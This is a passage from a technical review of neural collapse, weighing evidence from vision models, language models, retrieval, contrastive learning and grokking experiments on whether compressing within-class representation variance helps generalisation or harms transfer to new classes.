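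For example, suppose ten symmetrically arranged classes have means of length one, and both averages are off by 0.1 for each class. Even if train collapse is complete ($V_{\text{train}} = 0$), the bound on new examples is 0.18. Four times as much data would halve the differences and lower the bound to 0.08. The bound approaches zero only as the amount of data grows without limit.

This is compatible with the results of Hui and colleagues, who fix the number of examples, let training continue indefinitely, and find that some test variance remains. Galanti and colleagues start from collapse on the training set and let the number of examples grow, and the remaining test variance shrinks. Hui and colleagues object that only the limit of indefinite training describes a collapse, because with unlimited data almost no questions about learning remain. Kothapalli notes that both papers imply that test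 variance falls as the training set grows.

Train collapse alone also does not make the bound useful. The network that sends new images to random points has $V_{\text{train}} = 0$, but its class means all coincide on new images, so $A$ is infinite. Train collapse therefore carries over to new images only if the average representations already generalise, and the theorem does not explain why they do.

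Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. By Kothapalli's reading, the CDNV in Galanti and colleagues' experiments on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, was about ten times larger on test images than on training images. Both values still fell as training went on. Hui and colleagues count the test variance of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as a failure to collapse, but Kothapalli observes that it is about the same as the training variance of a ResNet152 on ImageNet. There is no agreed threshold for deciding which of these networks has collapsed.

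### How complete is collapse in practice?

Even on training images, collapse ranges from nearly complete to barely visible. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reread Papyan and colleagues' results and put the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at about $10^{-4}$ for MNIST and above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. The ImageNet figure may exaggerate the within-class spread, because Papyan and colleagues' measure heavily weights directions in which the class means hardly differ.

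Zhu and colleagues also compare a simpler ratio, the typical distance of an example from its class mean divided by the length of that mean. They measured $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ on MNIST with a ResNet-18, and cite earlier work for a value of 0.33 on ImageNet. The ratio for the six cats in the example, which spread in all directions, is 0.24, so an average ImageNet class is relatively more spread out. But the ratio doesn't account for how far apart the classes are.

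They give several reasons for the difference. ImageNet has more classes and more complicated images, so its training set is harder to fit. Practitioners often stop training when validation performance levels off, long before collapse could finish. Practitioners also crop, flip and distort the training images, which adds variation within each class, whereas Papyan and colleagues trained without such changes. Many useful networks therefore never come close to full train collapse.

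Within one network, the less compressed classes tend to be the less accurate ones. Zhu and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 100% of images in its best class and 16% in its worst, and that the features of low-accuracy classes vary more. This fits the view that compression helps, but some classes may contain more varied or ambiguous images, which would both spread out their representations and cause errors.

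### Language models

Language models offer a different test because their training often uses each piece of text only about once. Each example is new to the model, so fitting the training data differs little from predicting unseen text. If collapse comes from fitting the same examples repeatedly, these models should show little of it.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so one can treat each token as a class and the contexts that precede it as that class's members. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that this classification problem lacks the usual conditions for neural collapse. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the representation has dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops early. The same context can also precede different tokens. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written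 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. A model gives identical contexts the same representation, which cannot lie at two tokens' class means at once, so complete train collapse is impossible.

Partial collapse is still possible. Wu and Papyan trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters for one, three or ten passes through TinyStories. Larger models and longer training reduced the paper's measure of within-class variance. Lower variance was correlated with lower validation loss, the loss on held-out text, but model size and training time could have caused both.

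To control for this, they trained 21 copies of one small model for a single pass, changing only the order of the data. The table shows how much of the variation in validation loss each property explains ($R^2$) and the probability that a relationship at least this strong would arise by chance ($p$).

| Property | $R^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Low within-class variance | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.4870 |
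| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class means with final weights | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Equally good alignment for all classes | 0.00 | 0.9784 |
| Agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Wu and Papyan conclude that neural collapse may be a factor in generalisation in its own right, but the evidence for compression itself is weak. With seven tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, and within-class variance no longer passes. The spread of the class means, their alignment with the final weights and the nearest-mean rule still pass. Wu and Papyan caution that these results come from one small architecture and may not apply to larger models.

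Their measure of within-class variance has another problem. It is the CDNV divided once more by the squared distance between the class means, so doubling every activation cuts it to a quarter without changing any class's shape. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this variant produced a false result in an earlier version of the paper. Variance within groups of tokens had seemed to fall 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model, but a factor of 64 came from the difference in the models' widths. With the ordinary CDNV, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Some of Wu and Papyan's improvement with model size could have the same cause.

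Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance in the representations was between different contexts of the same next token, so within-class variance was about 4 to 11 times the between-class variance. The within-class share showed no consistent trend with model size across these 13 models. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, it was 69%.

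Changes during training are more directly relevant to generalisation. Abrahao sorted the tokens into ten groups and tracked the groups' CDNV through the training of several Pythia models. CDNV was lowest between steps 256 and 1,000, at 3.1 to 4.9, and rose to 4.8 to 9.0 by the end, so the groups became less compressed while validation loss continued to improve. In OLMo-2, a model from another family, CDNV also rose, from 3.33 to 4.05, but by less than the threshold Abrahao had set in advance.

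Abrahao argues that the remaining variance stores information about the context. Take a group of two tokens, "he" and "she", and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "he" when the next token is one of the two. To make $q$ depend on the context, the representation $h$ must also vary with the context. Abrahao proves that the group's variance $D$ satisfies

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar{q}(1-\bar{q})}{R^2}\, I,$$

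where $\bar{q}$ is the average of $q$, $I$ is the information that the context gives about the choice, and $R$ is the largest allowed length of the difference between the two tokens' final weights. The proof has three steps:

1. If the context is informative, $q$ must vary: its variance is at least $\bar{q}(1-\bar{q})I$.
2. $q$ depends on the difference between the two tokens' scores through an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. The variance of the score difference is therefore at least 16 times that of $q$.
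3. The score difference is the product of $h$ and a weight vector no longer than $R$, so $D$ is at least the variance of the score difference divided by $R^2$.

If $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, the formula requires a variance of at least $1.47/R^2$. The score difference requires $4.83/R^2$, so the bound is correct but loose. In 286 pairs of tokens from four trained models, the median variance of the score difference was 21 times the minimum.

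The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. A group of tokens is like a superclass that contains both cats and dogs. A network that put every member of that superclass at one point could not tell cats from dogs. The theorem limits collapse within such groups, but it does not rule out the contexts of a single token collapsing to one point. For single tokens, the obstacle to collapse is the ambiguity that Wu and Papyan describe.

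Small models can collapse almost completely when the labels are unambiguous and the training set repeats many times. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on 800 artificial inputs with eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. After 30 passes through the training set, labels that shared a colour or a shape had similar representations. By 10,000 passes, the largest model had moved towards the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse, in which a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star.

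The contrast with Abrahao's results fits Hui and colleagues' view that collapse comes from fitting a fixed training set. The comparison is not controlled, because real text also has ambiguous continuations and many more classes. Wu and Papyan varied the number of passes on the same text and found that within-class variance fell with more training, but they measured it with the variant of the CDNV that also falls when activations grow.

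## The view that compression discards what new classes need

A network that only has to separate animals from objects gains nothing from telling a cat apart from a horse. If training shrinks the representations of all animals to one point, they no longer contain the information needed to recognise cats later.

Hui and colleagues derive a limit on accuracy from this. Suppose a network is trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes grouped under two labels, "animals" and "objects", and collapses so completely that it maps every image, including unseen ones, to one of two points. A classifier that uses only these points can assign each point just one of the ten class names. If the classes are equally common, each name is correct for at most a tenth of all images, so accuracy cannot exceed 20%. In general, $K$ points allow an accuracy of at most $K/C$ on $C$ balanced classes.

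The limit applies only if new images collapse along with the training images, and Hui and colleagues found that they do not. The limit also concerns a task that subdivides the old classes. Even if all cats collapsed to one point and all dogs to another, the network could still map photographs of flowers anywhere. The argument therefore doesn't show how much ordinary, incomplete collapse harms performance, or whether it harms performance at all on classes that were absent from training.

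### Starting from a more collapsed network

Hui and colleagues tested incomplete collapse by training networks on two broad classes, saving checkpoints during training, and retraining each checkpoint on the original classes. For MNIST, they trained a network with three hidden layers to separate odd from even digits using 1,000 images, then retrained it on all ten digits using another 500. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 to separate vehicles from animals using 20,000 images of four kinds of each, then retrained it on all eight kinds using another 10,000.

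On both datasets, the checkpoints with more train collapse gave lower accuracy on the finer task. This result fits the argument, but the more collapsed checkpoints had generally also trained for longer on the two-class task, and long training can change a network's weights in other ways that make retraining harder. The MNIST test set had only 100 images, so an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

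The experiment also measures something slightly different from the 20% limit. Hui and colleagues used fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, starting from the trained weights, so the representation can change. The limit is about a fixed representation with a new classifier on top, usually a linear one, called a linear probe. Hui and colleagues left out their linear-probe results because accuracy was much lower than with fine-tuning.

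### Ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found that a network can look collapsed and still separate classes that its training labels merged. They merged the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The usual measures showed neural collapse into five groups, but within each group the representations formed two small clusters, one for each original class.

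They then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels:

1. Reduce the training representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Split each of the five groups into two clusters with k-means.
3. Treat the ten clusters as labels and fit a linear probe to the full representations.
4. Test the probe on new images, using the assignment of class names to clusters that gives the highest accuracy.

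The probe reached 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. If the representations had collapsed completely to five points, the probe could have reached at most 50%. The two clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

A small change to the earlier example shows how this is possible. Suppose the cats belong to two breeds, one centred at (4.01, 1, 1) and the other at (3.99, 1, 1), and each breed has a standard deviation of 0.001 along every axis. If the other classes are equally compact, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about 0.00002, which looks like complete collapse. But the breeds are 20 standard deviations apart, so a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly. The probe needs a weight of 500 on the first unit to make the two breeds' scores differ by 10, so a probe that penalises large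 weights might miss the difference.

Yang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and four well-separated clusters of inputs, two per label. If the sizes of the clusters and the network meet certain conditions, each hidden unit responds more to the centres of the clusters than to the noise in individual examples. After a limited number of training steps, two inputs from the same cluster therefore have much more similar representations than two from different clusters with the same label.

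Yang and colleagues saw the effect in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. It was also weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which combines five related classes. In the network's representations, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles. When they merged the same hundred classes at random instead, the network separated the original classes much better.

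This may explain why linear probes did so much worse for Hui and colleagues, who combined similar classes in groups of four, than for Yang and colleagues, who paired classes at random. Labels in practice usually group similar things, so Hui and colleagues' CIFAR-100 result is probably the better guide to what a network keeps.

### Finding images of unseen classes

Roth and colleagues tested image retrieval on classes that were absent from training. A retrieval network places images in a space where those of the same class should be close together, and a user searches for an image's nearest neighbours, so the network needs no fixed list of classes. They measured performance with recall at 1, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. They used three datasets, of birds, cars and products sold online.

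They trained ResNet50 networks with many different losses and compared recall with spectral decay, ρ, which is higher when fewer directions carry most of the variance. The correlation was below −0.63, so losses that spread the variance over more directions tended to do better on unseen classes. Recall was not consistently related to the average distance within classes, the average distance between classes or the ratio of the two across the three datasets. On birds and cars, though, recall tended to be higher when classes were wider relative to the gaps between them.

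The correlation alone doesn't show that variety within classes helps, because ρ is computed over all the training classes together and so also depends on the spread between them. The product dataset has 11,318 training classes, represented in 128 dimensions. A network could shrink every class to a point, spread the points evenly over the 128 dimensions, and still have a ρ of zero, the lowest possible value.

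### Pushing members of a class apart

Roth and colleagues' next experiment changes the classes more directly. Many retrieval losses use three images at a time: an anchor, another image of the same class, and an image of a different class. The triplet loss, for example, is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + 0.2\big),$$

where $d(a,p)$ is the distance from the anchor to the image of the same class and $d(a,n)$ is the distance to the image of the other class. Training pulls $p$ closer and pushes $n$ away until the distances differ by at least 0.2. Roth and colleagues add a regulariser that occasionally puts an image of the anchor's own class in the place of $n$. Training then pushes two members of the same class apart, which encourages the network to represent differences between them.

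The table shows recall at 1, in per cent, without and with this switching, averaged over five runs. β is the starting value of a distance threshold in the margin loss.

| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 61.50 → 63.57 | 75.78 → 81.06 | 73.21 → 74.36 |
| Margin, β = 0.6 | 62.50 → 64.93 | 77.70 → 82.37 | 77.38 → 77.58 |
| Margin, β = 1.2 | 63.09 → 63.32 | 79.86 → 81.11 | 78.43 → 78.52 |
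| Signal-to-noise ratio | 62.88 → 62.97 | 78.69 → 80.38 | 77.61 → 77.69 |
| Triplet | 62.87 → 63.28 | 79.13 → 81.17 | 77.39 → 77.33 |

The gains on cars are large compared with the standard deviations, which are at most 0.49 points. On birds, only the contrastive loss and the margin loss with β = 0.6 improve by more than half a point, and on products only the contrastive loss does. The product dataset has about five training images per class, so each class may contain little variation for the network to learn from.

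Roth and colleagues argue that switching helps the contrastive loss so much because it has more compression to undo. The contrastive loss pulls two images of a class together until their representations coincide, whereas the triplet loss stops once an image from another class is sufficiently farther away.

Roth and colleagues also show the mechanism in a toy example. The training classes are short lines that differ only in horizontal position, and the test classes differ only in vertical position. Without switching, a small network learned to ignore vertical position and mapped the test classes to a single point. With a switching probability of just 0.1%, the network kept those classes apart.

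### The spectra of single classes

The supplement to Roth and colleagues' paper shows that the singular values, averaged over individual classes, fell off more slowly in networks trained with switching. The regulariser therefore preserved more directions within each class, which ρ cannot show. This supports the idea that variety within classes helps with new ones, although switching also acts like a small amount of label noise, which could help in other ways.

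They also ran the opposite test, using Manifold Mixup, the method that Verma and colleagues designed to flatten classes. They added it to three retrieval losses (normalised softmax, triplet, and margin with β = 0.6) and trained on the birds. The representations became more compressed, both over the whole dataset and within single classes, and retrieval of unseen species got worse. (The supplement describes the more compressed representations as having lower ρ, but by the paper's own definition they should have higher ρ.)

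The same method improved accuracy on the training classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but reduced it on new bird species. This is the clearest conflict between the two views, but it disappears once we separate the two meanings of "generalise". Some of the drop on new bird species may also have come from mixing too strongly. Roth and colleagues set the mixing parameter α to 2. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, Manifold Mixup at that value reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, even though the model was tested on the same classes it was trained on.

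Roth, Milbich and colleagues later trained a 128-dimensional representation to reproduce the similarities between images in larger representations of up to 2,048 dimensions (*Simultaneous Similarity-based Self-Distillation for Deep Metric Learning*, 2021). With the margin loss (β = 1.2), recall rose from 79.86% to 86.45% on cars and from 63.09% to 67.21% on birds, while spectral decay fell. These gains are larger than those from switching, but the method also gives the small representation much more to learn from, so the gains are weaker evidence about compression.

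### Nine losses on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, eight with each of nine losses. The losses were cross-entropy, which they call softmax, and eight alternatives. Some alternatives add a penalty or noise near the output. Label smoothing replaces a fully certain label with a slightly uncertain one, and cosine softmax bases the scores on the angles between the representation and each class's weights.

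They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for eight other datasets. The table lists the losses in order of class separation, $R^2$, which is higher when members of a class point in more similar directions. Its last column shows accuracy on cars after fine-tuning the whole network. All figures except $R^2$ are percentages.

| Loss | ImageNet | $R^2$ | Food, probe | Cars, probe | Pets, probe | Cars, fine-tuned |
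|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Extra final-layer weight penalty | 77.7 | 0.572 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
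| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

Every alternative loss function increased class separation, and all but squared error significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet. But these gains were at most 0.9 points, while accuracy on cars fell by 4 to 45 points. Across the nine loss functions, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The pattern holds even without squared error, the extreme case, since accuracy on cars still falls from 60.3% to 36.7% across the other eight.

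Greater class separation doesn't always mean worse transfer. Logit normalisation separates the classes less than the extra weight penalty does, but transfers worse to both food and cars. The losses also changed how many units were active. With softmax, 92.8% of the activations in the penultimate layer were nonzero, compared with fewer than 25% for logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error. Having fewer active units could also make a representation less useful for new classes.

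Kornblith and colleagues found that accuracy on the original classes sometimes improved without more compression. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, improved ImageNet accuracy with little change in class separation. Longer training also did not always increase compression, since with softmax, class separation peaked early and then fell.

### One loss at different temperatures

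Kornblith and colleagues varied class separation without switching losses by changing only the temperature $\tau$ in cosine softmax. The score for a class is the cosine of the angle between the representation and that class's weights, divided by $\tau$, plus a constant.

A higher temperature requires larger differences in angle for the same confidence. Suppose all 999 wrong ImageNet classes have equal scores and the constants are the same. To give the right class a probability of 99%, its score must exceed the others by $\ln(999 \times 99)$, or about 11.5. This requires a difference between the cosines of 0.115 at $\tau = 0.01$, but 0.92 at $\tau = 0.08$. At the higher temperature, the representation must therefore point close to the direction of its class's weights, which leaves little room for variation.

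| Temperature | ImageNet | $R^2$ | Food, probe | Cars, probe | Flowers, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 66.0 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| 0.06 | 77.5 | 0.693 | 60.3 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 63.2 |

Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 hardly changes ImageNet accuracy but lowers accuracy on cars and flowers by 19 points each. Because the networks perform equally well on ImageNet, a difference in overall quality cannot explain why some transfer so much worse. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of nine losses, although temperature could still affect transfer through something other than class separation.

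There is a trade-off at low values of $\tau$. The network with $\tau = 0.01$ is 2.7 points worse on ImageNet than the best network, but it has the best features for nearly all the other datasets.

### Lost, or only missing from the last layer?

After fine-tuning, the differences between losses almost disappeared. Accuracy on cars ranged from 91.2% to 91.8% for all nine losses, including squared error, whose fixed features had reached only 15.3%. Averaged over the eight datasets, fine-tuned accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4%, and the best loss beat softmax by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

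Fine-tuning can teach a network features it did not learn in pretraining, so this result alone does not show that the information survived pretraining. But Kornblith and colleagues also compared the layers of networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in the last third of the network. The earlier layers, which were similar for every loss, probably still carried much of the information needed for the new tasks. Fine-tuning changes the later layers substantially, which would undo most of the damage.

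Hui and colleagues did find differences after fine-tuning. However, their networks had been trained on only two classes, and such a simple task may do little to make even the earlier layers represent finer distinctions. A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet must distinguish many similar classes.

Class separation also has a benefit when the classes stay the same. Kornblith and colleagues replaced the networks' final layers with new ones, fitted for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes using 40 held-out images per class. The softmax networks did worst in this test, and networks with greater class separation did substantially better. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that representations with greater class separation overfit to the training classes rather than to the training images.

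The pets dataset supports this interpretation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 correspond directly to ImageNet classes, and it was the only dataset where slightly more class separation consistently helped. Label smoothing reached 92.9% and softmax 92.0%. Whether compression helps or hurts therefore depends partly on how much the new task overlaps with the old one. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets with more classes could reduce the trade-off, because more later tasks would involve familiar classes.

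### A moderate amount of spread

A more recent experiment suggests that the best amount of variation is neither the smallest nor the largest. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, combined two losses. The supervised one pulls together all images of a class and tends to collapse them. The self-supervised one pulls together altered copies of the same image and pushes all other images away, even those of the same class. The total loss is

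$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{self-supervised}},$$

so $\alpha = 0$ uses only the class labels and $\alpha = 1$ ignores them.

Every representation has length 1, so the within-class and between-class variances add up to at most 1. Lee and colleagues prove that the representations with the lowest loss reach this maximum if there are enough dimensions, so more variance within classes means less between them. They also calculate that with ten classes, many images per class and a temperature of 0.5, the classes collapse unless $\alpha$ is above 0.549. At lower temperatures, a smaller $\alpha$ prevents collapse.

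They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted linear probes for 11 other datasets. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| $\alpha$ | Within-class variance | Average of 11 datasets | Birds | Dogs | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.014 | 68.00 | 36.05 | 62.04 | 57.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16 | 35.45 | 62.10 | 59.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42 | 37.35 | 62.39 | 59.78 |
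| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06 | 38.48 | 62.78 | 60.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72 | 35.99 | 61.56 | 61.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36 | 36.46 | 60.73 | 62.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.830 | 63.06 | 30.40 | 46.19 | 62.02 |

Average accuracy is highest at a variance of 0.133, but it is only 1.06 points higher there than near collapse. The table has no standard deviations, so part of this difference could be noise. The best amount of variation also depends on the task. Accuracy on food recognition keeps rising up to a variance of 0.325, where it is 4.7 points higher than near collapse, while accuracy on dog recognition starts falling before that point.

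At $\alpha = 1$, the network trained without any class labels, so the sharp drop in the last row is not good evidence that too much variation is harmful. In a smaller experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100. The fully collapsed networks did worst, and the best results came at variances between about 0.4 and 0.8.

Near-collapse probably does so little harm on ImageNet-100 because of where the variance was measured. During training, the network has two extra layers at the end, called a projector. Lee and colleagues measured variance at the projector's output but removed the projector before fitting the probes, so the layer they tested may have been much less compressed than the one in the table. Harun and colleagues compared the two places directly in a small vision transformer. The average error on new datasets was 63.53% with the more collapsed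 projector and 52.63% with the encoder before it.

### Pretrained vision transformers

If the last layers discard what new classes need, earlier layers should transfer better, especially to unfamiliar data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested this by fitting linear probes to each layer of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The final layers performed worse as the new dataset differed more from the pretraining data, while intermediate layers declined less. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) likewise finds that the best layer to probe is earlier when the difference is larger.

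The second of these papers considers neural collapse and the "tunnel effect" as possible explanations. In the tunnel effect, later layers compress representations that a linear classifier could already separate, which reduces accuracy on unfamiliar data. The paper also notes that most research on these effects used networks trained for one task, not large pretrained models.

Class compression can't be the only reason final layers perform poorly, because they can also do so in models that have no classes to compress. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes earlier work on networks trained to colour black-and-white pictures, whose middle layers were better for classification than their last ones. Models that learn to predict an image piece by piece show the same pattern. In both cases the last layers have to produce colours or pixels, so they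 may specialise in that and lose other information. Class collapse may be the same kind of specialisation in networks trained to classify.

Transfer also depends on which classes are compressed. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* cites evidence that pretrained models transfer better when their representations of the new dataset's classes are more collapsed. This is consistent with the results of Kornblith and colleagues, who measured the collapse of the original ImageNet classes. A network can cluster photographs tightly by car model only if it represents the differences between models, and training on ImageNet's broader vehicle classes does little to encourage that.

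## Whether compression causes generalisation

Most of the evidence so far compares networks that differ in both compression and accuracy. These comparisons can't show that one causes the other, because whatever made the networks differ may have changed each separately. Weight decay, for example, shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. This can pull the members of a class together and also make the network's output change more smoothly from one image to the next, so any rise in accuracy may come from the smoothness rather than the tighter classes. The gains from Manifold Mixup are ambiguous in the same way, because the method adds blended training examples as well as flattening each class's representation.

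The networks that Hui and colleagues constructed show that collapse on the training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Compression could still improve generalisation in networks produced by ordinary training, but this is harder to test.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To test whether compression improves generalisation, an experimenter would have to change how widely each class's representations spread without changing anything else that affects accuracy. Two groups of networks would share an architecture, training set, training length and set of random seeds, and would reach the same training loss, with class means equally far apart and weights of similar size. The experimenter would compress each class in one group and spread it out in the other, at several strengths, and check that the difference in spread also appears on new images before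 comparing accuracy.

No experiment below does all of this, and some of it may be impossible. A penalty that widens classes usually changes the class means and the weights too. The spread on new images depends partly on accuracy, because misclassified images tend to lie far from the mean of their own class.

### The timing of collapse in grokking

Some networks fit their training set long before they do well on new examples, a pattern that Power and colleagues described in 2022 and called grokking. A typical task is addition modulo a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The network memorises the half of the possible sums it trains on, but its accuracy on the other half stays low for a long time before suddenly climbing. This delay separates in time the changes that come with fitting the training set from those that come with generalising.

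Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on such tasks for a million steps with three random seeds. They tracked relative flatness, which is low at a flat minimum, and a clustering measure that sums a version of the CDNV over all pairs of classes. The clustering measure was already falling while the network was only memorising. Relative flatness stayed high until about the time generalisation began, then dropped sharply.

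Timing alone is weak evidence of causation. Collapse could still improve generalisation despite starting early, because its effect could be delayed. Flatness and test accuracy could change together because something else causes both. Han and colleagues acknowledge these limits and use interventions next.

### Suppressing collapse

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \gamma \cdot \text{NCC},$$

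where NCC is the clustering measure and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A high NCC means loose classes, so this loss rewards the network for avoiding collapse. With $\gamma = 0.001$, NCC dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training. Validation accuracy was about 78%, the same as without the penalty. This is the most direct evidence that a network can generalise equally well without collapse.

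However, 78% is low for CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues used no data augmentation, and the first layers of their network were designed for larger images. With random crops and flips and better-suited first layers, accuracy reached 94%, but the same penalty no longer raised NCC. A penalty ten times stronger made training unstable in both settings. The experiment therefore shows that a mediocre classifier doesn't need collapse, but leaves open whether a good one does.

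The penalty also changes more than the spread within classes. NCC rises when class means move closer together, and the angles between the means drifted from the symmetrical arrangement. A network can also raise NCC by adding variance in directions that its final layer ignores, like the brightness unit in Hui and colleagues' example. If that happened here, the experiment provides little evidence about variance that could cause errors.

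In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (October 2026), Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar used the same penalty to test a new measure, the magnitude potential ratio, which compares how well a point's own class covers it with how well the whole dataset does. On CIFAR-100, images with low ratios tended to be those that networks memorise individually (the rank correlation was −0.76 at the best setting). On CIFAR-10, the ratio followed nearly the same course in an ordinary ResNet-18 as in one with suppressed collapse.

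The ordinary network trained on 50,000 images for 400 epochs and the other on 40,000 images for 250, so the two were not closely matched. The comparison is also of the ratio, not accuracy. Torkamani and colleagues computed the ratio from the class scores, but the penalty acts on the layer before them. Variance that the final layer discards doesn't affect the scores, so the curves would look alike if the penalty had mostly added such variance.

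### Pushing networks towards sharp minima

In a second intervention, Han and colleagues rewarded sharp minima by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness, a measure that is larger for sharper minima, from the loss. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy fell.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | Sharp minima rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
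| Small vision transformer | ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT | SST-5 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

When they removed the reward halfway through the CIFAR-10 run, accuracy climbed back towards 78% and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They also raised the learning rate then, began to lower it on a schedule, and added weight decay, so the removal alone may not explain the recovery.

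These results suggest that flatness matters, but the paper's title overstates this by calling it necessary. With a tenth of the reward, the ResNet-18 stayed in a sharp minimum and its accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter limit on the size of the final weights, relative flatness was still high and accuracy was about 75%.

The reward also has a side effect. For one training example, the formula that Han and colleagues use is

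$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\Big(1 - \sum_c p_c^2\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The last factor is 0 for a fully confident prediction and 0.5 for a tie between two classes. Rewarding a high value thus rewards hesitant predictions, which could lower accuracy whatever the shape of the loss around the minimum.

Han and colleagues also prove a link between collapse and flatness. Suppose that $k$ classes have collapsed completely, that each class mean is a distance $M$ from the global mean, and that the final weights are $s$ times these centred means. Under a mild condition on the global mean, relative flatness is then at most about $s^2 k^3 M^4 e^{-sM^2k/(k-1)}$ when $s$ is large. For ten classes and $M = 1$, this bound drops from 1.5 at $s = 10$ to 0.00009 at $s = 20$. The classes are equally collapsed in both cases, but the larger final weights make the minimum flatter.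 The weights keep growing during training because this lowers the cross-entropy loss. Collapse can therefore lead to a flat minimum, but the flatness also depends on continued training.

### A bound from within-class variance

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give compression a larger role. They prove that the error on new examples is at most

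$$\sum_c p(c) \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{1}{1 + m_{ck}^2 / V_c}.$$

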